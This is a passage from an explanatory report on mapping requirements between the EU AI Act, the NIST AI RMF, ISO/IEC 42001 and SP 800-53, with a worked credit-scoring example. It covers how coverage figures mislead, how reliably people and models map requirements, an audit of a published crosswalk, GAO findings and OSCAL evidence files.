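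Mapping through a hub can also miss a real connection. Open Security Architecture finds that SP 800-53 has gaps when compared with NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors, including gaps on deadlines for reporting to regulators. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. If the hub has no control for reporting deadlines, the mapping omits both laws' deadlines, and a search through the hub won't show that one reporting procedure might serve both.

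A hub is still useful for finding possible matches. The credit company could use one to list the requirements that its bias report might help to meet. If it wants to rely on six of them, someone has to compare six pairs directly, which is far less work than building 45 complete mappings.

Logic software can check hub links more strictly when the linked texts are formal vocabularies. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) gives each link a strength that the definitions on both sides support, and measures the coherence of each pair of vocabularies. It cites an earlier evaluation in which even hand-curated mappings could be incoherent, meaning that the combined vocabulary contained categories that nothing could belong to. Logic software can't check the open wording of the AI Act in this way.

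### Why coverage percentages mislead

Vendors often summarise a mapping as a single percentage. TheArtOfService's *EU AI Act vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* gives 91 per cent coverage, while its *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs EU AI Act* gives 8 per cent from the same 119 links.

| What the company counted | Items counted | Items in total | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act items with at least one link | 39 | 43 | 91 |
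| SP 800-53 controls with at least one link | 86 | 1,014 | 8 |
| SP 800-53 controls that AI Act work evidences, after review | 24 | 1,014 | 2.4 |

The first two figures differ because the company divides the AI Act into 43 items and SP 800-53 into 1,014. A short list almost always scores well against a long one because each of its items has so many possible matches. Neither figure measures how much of the AI Act an organization already complies with by following SP 800-53.

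The count also treats any link as full coverage. TheArtOfService links Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to a control on security and privacy architectures. With that link, Article 15 counts as covered, even though a description of a system's architecture doesn't show how many defaulters a credit model misses.

The 2.4 per cent comes from a stricter procedure, in which reviewers argued against each link and counted only the controls for which AI Act work still supplied evidence. TheArtOfService explains that this figure measures something different from the 91 per cent. It has not published a reviewed figure for the opposite direction, which a company with SP 800-53 controls would need when preparing for the AI Act.

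The company counts gaps less carefully. One page shows both "0" and "25" gaps for the AI Act, although 39 of the 43 items have links, which leaves four without. The other page shows both 895 and 951 gaps for SP 800-53, although 86 of the 1,014 controls have links, which leaves 928 without. The figure of 895 equals 1,014 controls minus 119 links, but controls and links are different units. The same subtraction for the AI Act would give a negative number, which may be why the page shows zero.

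Even with a careful count, coverage depends on how an editor divides the text into requirements. If a framework has four requirements and three link to another framework, its coverage is 75 per cent. If someone splits the fourth into three, coverage falls to 50 per cent, though nobody's duties have changed. A more useful summary would give the number of requirements in each relation, for example "2 equal, 5 contained, 20 overlapping, 16 without a match", and state which framework's requirements it counts.

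### What published crosswalks record

Four published resources for AI show how much the contents of a crosswalk can vary. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen crosswalks that NIST or users of the AI RMF have prepared. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping covers the AI RMF in more detail. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, starts from weaknesses in generative AI systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) groups the requirements of the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 into eight broad domains.

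| Resource | What it links | What it records about each link |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | The AI RMF and other standards, laws and guidelines | Up to each provider; NIST's listing conditions don't call for a relation type |
| Secure Controls Framework | The AI RMF and the organisation's own hub | Rationale, set-theory relation, and a strength of 5, 8 or 10 |
| OWASP | 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks | Which controls address the vulnerability |
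| Dhiman | Three frameworks and eight domains | The main articles, functions and clauses in each domain |

NIST checks that a crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately and doesn't advertise a product. NIST doesn't endorse the other framework or suggest that either text fully covers the other. NIST also requires the other resource to be free to use online, yet its list of crosswalks includes Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO sells.

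The Secure Controls Framework records the most about each link. Of the first 76 rows in its AI RMF mapping, 64 are "intersects with", 11 are "subset of" and one is "equal". Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly where there are few "intersects with" links, because that relation shows only that two items share something. Software can convert every relation except "intersects with" into a supportive mapping. For 84 per cent of these rows, the reader therefore still has to work out what the two items share.

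The strength score should help with this, but it is hard to interpret. In those 76 rows, every "subset of" or "equal" relationship has a 10, so the score adds information only to the overlaps, which have a 5 or an 8. All the 8s belong to three general controls, on publishing documentation, operational security and standard operating procedures. Govern 1.3, which is about risk tolerance, unexpectedly has a higher score with operational security (8) than with the hub's own control on risk tolerance (5).

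OWASP's crosswalk matches each weakness, such as instructions hidden in a document that a chatbot reads, with controls that would help against it, so it is in effect a supportive mapping. It is more useful to a company that runs a chatbot than to the credit company, whose scoring model doesn't generate text. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, describes an earlier version that covers 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Software can read each entry in that version and produce a report on the gaps for one framework.

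Dhiman deliberately maps requirements at a coarser level, by domain. The human oversight domain, for instance, links Article 14 of the AI Act to the AI RMF's material on how people and AI work together and to the oversight controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman argues that tables of individual controls can mislead because the AI Act governs a system, the AI RMF a way of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation. The same product can be high-risk under the AI Act but have little remaining risk when measured under the AI RMF, so the taxonomy keeps the assessments separate.

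Domains this broad help the credit company organise its files and share out the work, but they can't show whether a particular bias report satisfies a particular article. Dhiman illustrates the taxonomy with two examples, one a credit-scoring system, but has not yet tested it on real systems or measured how much duplicated work it removes.

### How reliably people and models map

People and language models are both fairly good at judging how two given requirements relate, but finding the right pairs in two long documents is harder.

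Most studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two mappers give the same answer on 90 of 100 pairs, and each calls 80 "related". By chance alone, they would agree on 68% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

When Hamer and colleagues extended their mapping in 2026, two researchers independently judged 437 candidate links and disagreed on 26, for a kappa of 0.85. Judging these links was easier than the original search because at least two of the four methods had already suggested each one.

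*RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 pairs of American and European medicines requirements on the same topics. Two annotators judged whether the regulators agreed, whether they diverged, or whether one was silent, and their agreement score was also 0.85. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on silence (0.98) and less well on the other two categories (about 0.8). Neither held a formal qualification in regulatory affairs, though many of the pairs came from published expert comparisons.

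Matching a company's documents to requirements seems somewhat harder. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), two security researchers judged whether an organisation's policies covered each of 1,007 controls fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for another.

None of these studies compares the AI Act with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, where the broad wording may leave more room for disagreement. Many mappings also have no measure of agreement because a single person made them. *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software engineering, reports that one curator produced and reviewed its mappings and recorded a reason for each row, with no independent expert review. Still, its curated links match an outside reference far better than links based on similar text.

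On the medicines pairs, the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. A program that compared words and numbers scored 0.51. Running the model on all 101 pairs cost about ten cents. In Hamer and colleagues' trial, the older GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as two human mappers on 82 per cent of 150 pairs.

A good average can hide a specific weakness, as Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, showed with 20 controls for AI systems. A language model had to classify each control by its role in managing risk. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.847, and it never invented a category. Other tests went less well:

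- It told apart only three of eight pairs of similarly worded controls, in which one control assesses a threat and the other resists it.
- When Voicu reworded a control without changing its meaning, the model kept its answer in 79 per cent of cases.
- For 11 controls, Voicu could also derive an answer by chaining published crosswalks, and the model agreed with seven of them.

The sample is small, and the last test doesn't show whether the model or the chain was wrong. But the difference between assessing a threat and resisting it matters to an auditor, since a company that monitors attacks may do nothing to stop them.

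Models have made many more errors when they had to find the links themselves. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested models on assigning 84 components of an IT system to modules of IT-Grundschutz, a German catalogue of baseline security measures. The best model found 102 of the 137 correct links and added 162 wrong ones. A reviewer would have to read all 264 suggestions, reject most of them and find the 35 links the model missed.

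One remedy is to let a model propose links and have fixed rules check them. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 requirements from four security and privacy frameworks. Its software accepts a proposal only if both requirements exist, the relation type is permitted, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. These checks catch invented clauses, but they also reject any correct link that NIST hasn't listed. They would help little with a new law that has no published references.

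Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their curated mappings with NIST's references, and four matched exactly. The other three pointed to different controls in the same family. The team doesn't count these as mistakes, but an auditor who asks for evidence of one particular control might. Matching by shared keywords did much worse, scoring about 0.30 out of 1 against the curated links.

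Several of these tests used small or older models. Current models would probably find more of the links and add fewer false ones, but they can't remove the uncertainty about pairs on which experts disagree.

### Keeping a mapping up to date

A mapping is valid only for the two versions that the mapper compared. NIST lists a crosswalk from January 2023 that covers the AI Act, but it refers to the proposed Act. The EU adopted the final text more than a year later, and no other entry in the list names the Act. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, also dates from January 2023 and used a final draft of the standard, but NIST now marks it as superseded by a revision from August 2025.

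Hamer and colleagues keep a revision history with the date and content of each release and the versions of both catalogues. According to this history, version 1.1 added links without removing any and raised the number of attack techniques covered from 94 to 136, but a later sentence in the document still gives 94 for version 1.1.

A row in the credit company's own mapping could record the following.

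| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 |
| To | Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF, version 1.0 |
| Purpose | To find AI Act evidence that the company can reuse for the AI RMF |
| Rationale and relation | Functional; intersects with |
| Reason | Both call for an examination of bias, but Article 10 concerns the data sets |
| Still missing | Fairness results for the finished model |
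| Mapper and reviewer | Two named members of staff |
| Confidence | High |
| Last review | 1 December 2026 |

Someone other than the mapper should review the mapping. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts look at a representative sample before the mapper completes the rest, because this reduces individual bias and inconsistency. Reviewers can check the reason the mapper gives for each relation.

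Confidence marks are particularly useful for entries labeled "no relationship". A mapper can show that two requirements overlap by quoting both, but to show that a framework contains nothing on a topic, the mapper has to search all of it and may still miss a passage. Wu and colleagues searched the regulators' guidance for each of the 21 cases where they report finding nothing, and still treat all 21 as only moderately certain.

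When legislators amend a law, the work of updating a mapping depends on what they changed. Among other things, the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. This alters a date but not the relation between Article 10 and Measure 2.11, so the company can update one field. Dhiman keeps the parts of the taxonomy separate so that a new deadline doesn't force anyone to rebuild the rest. Checklists are more likely to need revision. The earlier OWASP version that Guilherme Junior describes advertised an "August 2026 compliance checklist" for the AI Act, which needed revising for high-risk systems after the postponement.

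New wording takes more effort to map. Article 77 now mentions a machine-readable format, so a mapper has to reread every row that cites it. Article 4a, on sensitive data, is new, so no existing row cites it and the mapper has to search all of the other frameworks in full for a counterpart.

A hub also reduces this work. If one of 10 directly mapped frameworks changes, nine mappings need attention, compared with one when the frameworks are mapped through a hub. If the hub itself changes, all 10 mappings need attention. In either case, the maintainers should also repeat any quality tests. *AppSec Core*, for example, reran its comparison with an outside reference on a later state of the mapping.

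The bias report for version 4.2 stays the same, but the list of requirements the company can submit it for may shrink or grow. When the company submits the report, it should therefore note which version of the mapping it used.

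## What is lost when a requirement is translated

A crosswalk row can pair the right clauses and still mislead, because clauses on the same subject may differ in who must act, when, or to what standard. The table lists seven such differences between the AI Act and the AI RMF. The AI RMF wording comes from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which NIST is now revising. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the wording of Article 8.

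| What differs | AI Act | AI RMF | How a company could meet only the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | High-risk systems "shall comply with the requirements" (Article 8(1)) | "Actions do not constitute a checklist" | It skips the outcomes that don't suit it |
| Person bound | The bank must give oversight to competent, trained people (Article 26(2)) | "Processes for operator and practitioner proficiency" (Map 3.4), in whichever organisation uses the framework | The supplier designs a training process and the bank trains nobody |
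| Object | Documentation of the whole system (Article 11) | "The AI model is explained, validated, and documented" (Measure 2.9) | It describes the model but not the cut-off score that leads to a refusal |
| Interest protected | Remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights "is judged to be acceptable" (Article 9(5)) | Remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" (Measure 2.6) | It bases its tolerance on its own likely losses |
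| Threshold | Logs kept for at least six months (Article 19) | Behaviour is "monitored when in production" (Measure 2.4) | It watches a live display and deletes the logs after a week |
| Timing | Documentation complete before the system goes on sale (Article 11) | "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools" are documented (Measure 2.1) | It writes up the test a month after launch |
| Assessor | An outside body, for some products (Article 43) | "Internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" can take part (Measure 1.3) | A second team in the same company reviews a medical device |

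A company can resolve some of these differences by following the stricter rule. If it keeps its logs for six months and finishes its documentation before launch, it also satisfies the looser rule. Differences in what the rules cover or whose interests they protect are harder to resolve, because evidence gathered for one rule doesn't address the other. Collecting more data on the company's own losses, for instance, won't show how a refusal harms an applicant.

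Requirements also get lost in the other direction. The AI RMF has outcomes on the environmental impact of training (Measure 2.12) and on the diversity of the team that makes decisions about risk (Govern 3.1). Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act have no equivalent, so a company that starts from those articles and looks for matches in the AI RMF will miss both.

### Article 9 and the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

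ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk assessment in clause 6.1.2, risk treatment in 6.1.3 and the impact of AI systems on people and society in 6.1.4. Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require the organisation to put these into practice. These clauses look like a close match for Article 9 of the AI Act when compared only by topic.

The AI Act and ISO's vocabulary define "risk" differently. In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In ISO's vocabulary, it is the effect of uncertainty, an effect that may be good or bad and that an organisation judges in relation to its own objectives.

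The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, considers this difference fundamental. Its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains why the EU could not simply adopt existing international standards. Those standards tend to concentrate on "protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. They also focus on the organisation, whereas the Act regulates a product from its first design until after its sale. The brief gives its authors' views, but the Commission's *General FAQ* takes a similar position on ISO/IEC 42001.

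Suppose the credit company finds that its model refuses many self-employed women because their income is irregular, even though they would have repaid. It estimates that the lost business costs it €40,000 a year and better income data would cost €200,000 a year. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to assess the effect on these women and take the result into account. But the standard doesn't limit how much harm the company may accept. If management approves the remaining risk and records its reasons, the company can keep its certificate.

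Article 9 starts from the harm to the women. The provider must first remove or reduce it through design, as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for what remains and inform the bank. Cost has some bearing, since the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. But the company would have to weigh the €200,000 against what the women lose, and its own €40,000 is a poor measure of those losses. It would also have to test its solution against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The JRC expects standards for the Act to require such tests as proof that a safeguard works.

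An Article 9 file would not qualify the company for an ISO certificate either. The certificate also depends on leadership, resources and internal audits across the organisation, and a risk file for one credit model contains little about these.

The company can still reuse much of the work. The ISO impact assessment should already list the groups that the model could harm, which gives the company a start on Article 9. The JRC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains relevant technical and organisational clauses that new European standards could refer to. In the crosswalk, the company could enter "intersects with" for this pair and add what is missing: a limit on harm to applicants, design changes considered before other safeguards, and test results for this version of the model.

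A crosswalk also can't transfer the legal effect of a harmonised standard. According to the JRC, a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894, for which NIST lists a crosswalk, is guidance on managing AI risk. It may help a company with Article 9, but matching rows in a crosswalk, however many, would not oblige an authority to presume that the company complies.

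### Article 14 and human oversight in the AI RMF

Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. It lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The AI RMF covers the same subject across several outcomes.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Nearest AI RMF outcome | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
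| Understand the system's limits and notice when something is wrong | Map 2.2: document the system's knowledge limits and how people may oversee its output | The loan officer can detect a fault, not just read about the limits |
| Stay aware of the temptation to trust the score too much | Map 3.4: operator proficiency | An explicit duty; no AI RMF outcome names this bias |
| Interpret the score correctly | Measure 2.9: interpret output in its context | The officer, as well as the developer, can do so |
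| Disregard or reverse the result in a particular case | Manage 4.1: monitoring plans that include "appeal and override" | A working override for each application |
| Stop the system | Manage 2.4: mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that misbehave | The person overseeing the system can halt it during use |

Under Map 3.5, the closest match by title, organisations define, assess and document "processes for human oversight" in line with their own policies. Govern 3.2 adds that policies should define who is responsible for oversight.

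Suppose the company's policy requires a bank manager to review 50 refusals every month. The company writes this process down, assesses it once a year and files the results, which is enough for Map 3.5. But the bank's software sends out refusal letters automatically, and the manager can't reverse a decision or stop the model, so the system would probably fail Article 14. A different supplier might build a good override and a stop button but have no oversight policy. That supplier could satisfy Article 14 and still fail Map 3.5 and Govern 3.2.

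To show that oversight works, a company needs evidence from people using the system. The JRC expects standards to set out how to test whether oversight prevents or reduces risk, "involving natural persons as required". An experiment in which loan officers look for deliberately wrong scores would fit that description, but a signed policy would not.

A crosswalk that treats each article separately also drops the links between them. Under Article 8(1), a provider must take its risk management system into account when complying with the other requirements. That system helps the provider decide what level of human oversight is "effective" for its product (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A monthly review might be enough for a system that suggests which customers to call about a new savings account, but would hardly be enough for one that refuses loans. If the row for Article 14 doesn't refer to the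 Article 9 file, an assessor has no basis for judging whether the oversight is sufficient.

### An audit of a published crosswalk

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues open their article with a table that links seven concerns in the AI Act to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF. The AI Act articles are correct, but many of the other references are wrong.

The check below uses the full text of the AI RMF outcomes, but only the titles of the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses and controls. The titles come from Microsoft's crosswalk, published by NIST, which uses the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk cites Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A under the same numbers. Titles can show that a reference concerns a different subject, but they can't confirm that two clauses match.

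| AI Act article | ISO item in the table, and its actual subject | AI RMF item in the table, and its actual subject | Closer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A.5.3 "Risk treatment": documentation of impact assessments | Manage 2.2: sustaining the value of deployed systems | Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3; Map 5.1, Manage 1.3 |
| 10, data | A.7.4 "Data quality": correct | Measure 2.6: safety risks | Map 2.3, Measure 2.11 |
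| 11, documentation | A.6.2.4 "Activity records": verification and validation | Govern 1.3: how much risk management is needed | A.6.2.7; Map 2.2, Measure 2.1 |
| 12, logging | A.6.2.4 "Activity records": verification and validation | Govern 1.3: how much risk management is needed | A.6.2.8; Measure 2.4, in part |
| 13, transparency | A.8 "Transparency": correct, but a whole group of controls | Map 3.5: human oversight | A.8.2; Map 2.2, Measure 2.9 |
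| 14, human oversight | A.8 "Transparency": information that may help an overseer | Govern 6.3: does not exist | A.6.1.3 and A.9.3, in part; Map 3.5, Govern 3.2, Manage 2.4 |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | A.5.4 "Residual risk": impact on individuals and groups | Measure 2.7: correct for security and resilience, not for accuracy | A.6.2.4; Measure 2.5 |

Ten of the 14 references have the wrong label, concern a different subject or don't exist. A.5.3 isn't the control for treating risk, though a generous reader might accept it because impact assessments contribute to risk management. Elsewhere in the article, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues correctly cite clause 6.1.3 for risk treatment. Some entries would be correct in another row. Map 3.5 belongs one row lower, beside human oversight, and A.6.2.4 belongs beside accuracy.

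A software lookup could catch the reference to Govern 6.3, because Govern 6 stops at 6.2. The reference to Govern 1.3 is harder to catch because that outcome exists. If the credit company relied on that row, it might send its scoring logs when a US bank asked how it decides how much risk management it needs.

These errors weaken the claim that one file citing all three frameworks can eliminate triple documentation, because the file saves work only if its citations lead to the right requirements. They don't affect the article's credit-scoring test, in which software compares measurements with thresholds without using the table.

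Microsoft's crosswalk also mislabels some entries. It titles B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another, and it gives B.3.2, on roles and responsibilities, the title of a clause on management reviews. The reference numbers are usually right, so a reader can spot the inconsistent rows by comparing them.

### A medical device in the wrong annex

The second system that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested outlines anatomical structures in CT scans. They place it under point 5(a) of Annex III, as a safety component of a medical device. But point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare, and this system does not decide eligibility.

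Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, a medical device with AI is high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. The article also mentions that regulation, but as an additional set of rules rather than the reason the device is high-risk.

The mistake would change several things for a provider:

- **Assessor.** A provider under point 5(a) checks its own system. For a medical device, a notified body (an outside assessor that a national authority has designated) examines the AI Act requirements as part of the device assessment. Team-NB, the association of these bodies for medical devices, confirms that the 2026 amendments kept this integrated procedure. It warns that the bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, so a manufacturer should ask whether its assessor will have one.
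- **Date.** The article gives August 2026 for the high-risk duties, which is now out of date. Since the duties for Annex I products start eight months after those for Annex III, a manufacturer that used the wrong annex would prepare too early.
- **Applicable articles.** Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so Articles 9 to 15 apply to them directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, as the amended Article 2(2) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies. A crosswalk for "Annex I products" would need to separate the two.
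- **Future changes.** The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a pending Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and limit the AI Act's role. A provider that had filed its product under public benefits might not notice.

Starting too early wastes some effort. But a manufacturer that assessed its own device when it needed a notified body could not lawfully sell it, even though the test results would be the same in either case.

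### Shared controls with different numbers

A mapping can also be correct in every row and still leave out the values that matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found this in security rules for state agencies that use federal data. Its report *Cybersecurity* (2020) compared the rules set by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA).

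GAO used NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue as a common list and chose 616 controls and control enhancements that require each organisation to fill in a value, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks. The agencies often chose the same control but filled in different values.

| | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long to keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 |
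| Failed logins before lockout | 3 within 15 minutes | At most 5 | At most 3 within 120 minutes | 3 to 5 |
| How often to assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No frequency given |
| Requirements with conflicting values | 139 of 281 (49%) | 72 of 118 (61%) | 131 of 220 (60%) | 48 of 61 (79%) |

The last row adds up to 390 requirements. GAO counted each agency separately, so a control on which all four agencies disagree can appear four times. The policies also contained 86 requirements that were each unique to one agency.

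Some of these "conflicting" requirements can be met together. A state that locks accounts after three failures within 120 minutes satisfies all four login rules, and one that keeps its records for ten years meets every retention period. Adopting the strictest value often works, if the state can afford it. It fails when one rule's minimum is higher than another's maximum. SSA doesn't allow a lockout after fewer than three attempts, so a state couldn't also comply with an agency that required one after two.

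The differences created extra work and expense even when a state could meet every agency's requirements. Of the 46 state security chiefs who answered GAO's question about the effects, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and purchases. GAO accepted that agencies may have good reasons to differ, because they protect different data under different laws, but wanted them to record those reasons. SSA told the auditors that it had mapped its controls to NIST's but could not produce the mapping.

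The agencies have since done most of what GAO asked, and by early 2026 GAO had closed 11 of its 12 recommendations. In the open one, GAO asks CMS to show that it sought other agencies' views on its requirements. The FBI aligned its policy more closely with SP 800-53 in 2023, which removed many of the differences. The IRS now considers whether another federal assessment can replace a full assessment of its own. SSA accepts outside assessments only if they have the same scope, depth and breadth as its own, so a matching control number is not enough.

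GAO's status notes don't give a new count of conflicting values, so we don't know how many remain. The problem is still widespread for private companies. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found that 80 of 117 federal regulations had reporting requirements that might duplicate others, and that efforts to harmonise them had made limited progress.

### The case for an imperfect mapping

Supporters of crosswalks can reply that these differences exist whether or not anyone maps them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe the present situation as "three documentation streams, zero interoperability". If the credit company keeps separate folders for the AI Act, ISO and US banks, nobody may notice that the monthly review in one falls short of the override required in another. If a crosswalk row links the two and adds "still missing: an override for each application", an engineer can see what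 to build.

GAO's findings support this reply. Its auditors saw that four agencies had set four different retention periods because the auditors had matched the agencies' policies to the same NIST control. The states had dealt with these differences for years, but a common list made it possible to count them and assign someone to reduce them.

The argument works for a mapping that records what each link leaves out, but it is much weaker for a bare list of clause numbers. Staff with separate folders at least know they have to read both texts, while staff who see the clauses matched in a row may assume somebody else has already done so. If they used the table by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, they would usually be reading the wrong outcome.

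### How to test a crosswalk

A company can test a crosswalk before relying on it, without checking every row.

1. **Sample rows at random.** If a tenth of the rows in a long crosswalk are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^20). Twenty correct rows are reassuring, but they are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent. In a table of seven rows, check them all.
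2. **Read both sources.** Use the current official text of each clause, not the label in the crosswalk, and compare the seven points in the first table of this section. Look up any number or value that the clause leaves to the organisation.
3. **Look for missing rows.** Pick some requirements from each framework without looking at the crosswalk, then search for them in it. In the table by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, this would reveal that Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, is absent, although three of their five credit-scoring controls concern fairness.
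4. **Try to satisfy one side while failing the other.** Invent a company that does exactly what one clause requires and no more, then assess it under the other clause. Repeat this in the opposite direction. The bank manager who reviews 50 refusals a month but can't reverse any of them is such a case. If the crosswalk marks Map 3.5 and Article 14 as equal, that one example is enough to reject the row.

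## Recording controls and evidence in a machine-readable file

Once the credit company has checked its crosswalk, it needs somewhere to keep the controls, the test results and the links between them. If it invented its own file format, every bank and auditor would need new software to read it. OSCAL, NIST's family of file formats, is the most developed shared option. It comes from computer security and has no built-in fields for fairness or accuracy, so one research team has extended it for AI and others have proposed different formats.

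### One control in seven documents

OSCAL consists of "models", or types of document. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) lists seven, in three layers: controls, implementation and assessment. A company can write each document in XML, JSON or YAML, which are common formats for structured data, and software can convert between them without losing information.

Suppose the credit company writes a control called BIAS-1, which requires every group's approval rate to be at least a set fraction of the highest group's rate. Version 4.2 of the model passes when applicants are grouped by sex, with a ratio of 0.85. But it would approve 42 per cent of applicants under 25, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 40 to 59, a ratio of 0.70.

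| Document | Purpose | What the credit company writes |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Lists controls | BIAS-1, with the minimum ratio left blank |
| Profile | Selects controls for a use and fills in the blanks | BIAS-1 applies to credit scoring, with a minimum of 0.80 |
| Component definition | Describes how a product or tool can help meet controls | The company's testing tool calculates approval ratios |
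| System security plan | Describes how one system meets its controls | The test team runs the tool before each release of the scoring model |
| Assessment plan | Sets out what the assessors will test, how and when | Test version 4.2 on past applications, by sex and by age group |
| Assessment results | Records what the assessors did and found | Sex: 0.85, satisfied. Age: 0.70, not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Tracks unresolved problems | A named manager must correct the age result by 15 January |

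The documents refer to each other instead of repeating text. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, a results file must point to an assessment plan, which identifies the system. An auditor who finds the 0.70 result can follow the references back to the 0.80 threshold and check whether the company set it before the test.

A file must get a new identifier and modification date whenever its content changes, so that software can detect the change. This works only if everyone follows the rule. Someone who wants to hide an edit can leave both fields unchanged, so outsiders also need signatures.

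GAO found that four US agencies had chosen the same controls but filled in different values. In OSCAL, the agencies could share one catalogue and publish four profiles, and software could list every difference between the profiles. A crosswalk between two catalogues would miss these differences because a catalogue can leave the values blank. A company that needs to compare thresholds should therefore map the profiles.

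### Observations, risks and findings

A results file keeps measurements apart from judgements. An observation is what somebody saw or measured, a risk is the harm that could follow, and a finding is the assessor's conclusion about whether the system achieves a control's objective. The credit company's result for age might look like this, with shortened identifiers and several required fields left out:

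```yaml
observations:
  - uuid: obs-17
    description: Would approve 420 of 1,000 applicants under 25
      and 1,800 of 3,000 aged 40 to 59
    methods: [TEST]
    props:
      - name: approval-ratio
        ns: urn:example:lender
        value: "0.70"
    collected: 2026-11-20T09:14:00Z
risks:
  - uuid: risk-04
    title: Refusals of young applicants
    statement: The model may refuse creditworthy people under 25
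    status: open
findings:
  - uuid: find-09
    title: Minimum approval ratio by age group
    target:
      type: objective-id
      target-id: bias-1-age
      status:
        state: not-satisfied
    related-observations:
      - observation-uuid: obs-17
    related-risks:
      - risk-uuid: risk-04
```

The `ns` line marks the approval ratio as a property defined by the company, to distinguish it from another organisation's property of the same name.

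Because the finding only points to the observation, other findings can point to it too. If a bank's contract requires a ratio of just 0.65, the company can add a second finding, "satisfied", based on the same measurement. OSCAL thus lets the company use one test for several rulebooks without storing the result twice.

An observation can contain evidence from a person or a machine, and NIST does not require the output of any particular tool. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) lists interview notes, screenshots and photographs among the attachments for a results file. The company could therefore also record an experiment in which loan officers look for deliberately wrong scores.

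A finding's status is "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". If a system meets only part of a control, the assessor has to divide the control into smaller objectives, as the company did with sex and age, or explain the result in a comment. A results file can also include the assessor's signed-off statements, a log of when each step started and ended, and a date on which the results expire. An expiry date is especially useful for a credit model, because a bias test on version 4.2 provides little evidence about version 4.3.

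Few compliance officers would want to edit such a file by hand. NIST's *OSCAL Blog Posts* describe how the software firm Container Solutions built a compliance tool on OSCAL but changed the terminology and simplified the interface so that engineers could use it without learning OSCAL's concepts.

### The control-mapping model

NIST (2025) added an eighth document type to OSCAL, the mapping model for crosswalks, in version 1.2.0 on 12 December 2025. Ten days earlier, Iorga and Nguyen had still described it in a draft as work in progress. The later release 1.2.3 fixed security problems and left all the models unchanged.

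A mapping file can record the relation between two controls, the rationale for comparing them, the people responsible, a confidence score and any gaps. These fields cover most of what the credit company put in its own mapping row. Both sets of requirements must first exist as OSCAL catalogues or profiles. NIST publishes several of its security documents in this form, including SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework, but Iorga and Nguyen's list of them does not include the AI RMF.

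NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* illustrates the mapping model with the rules "Implement TLS" and "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above", where TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The first rule is a subset of the second when they are compared by wording, because the second adds a condition. But it is a superset when they are compared by function, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the second.

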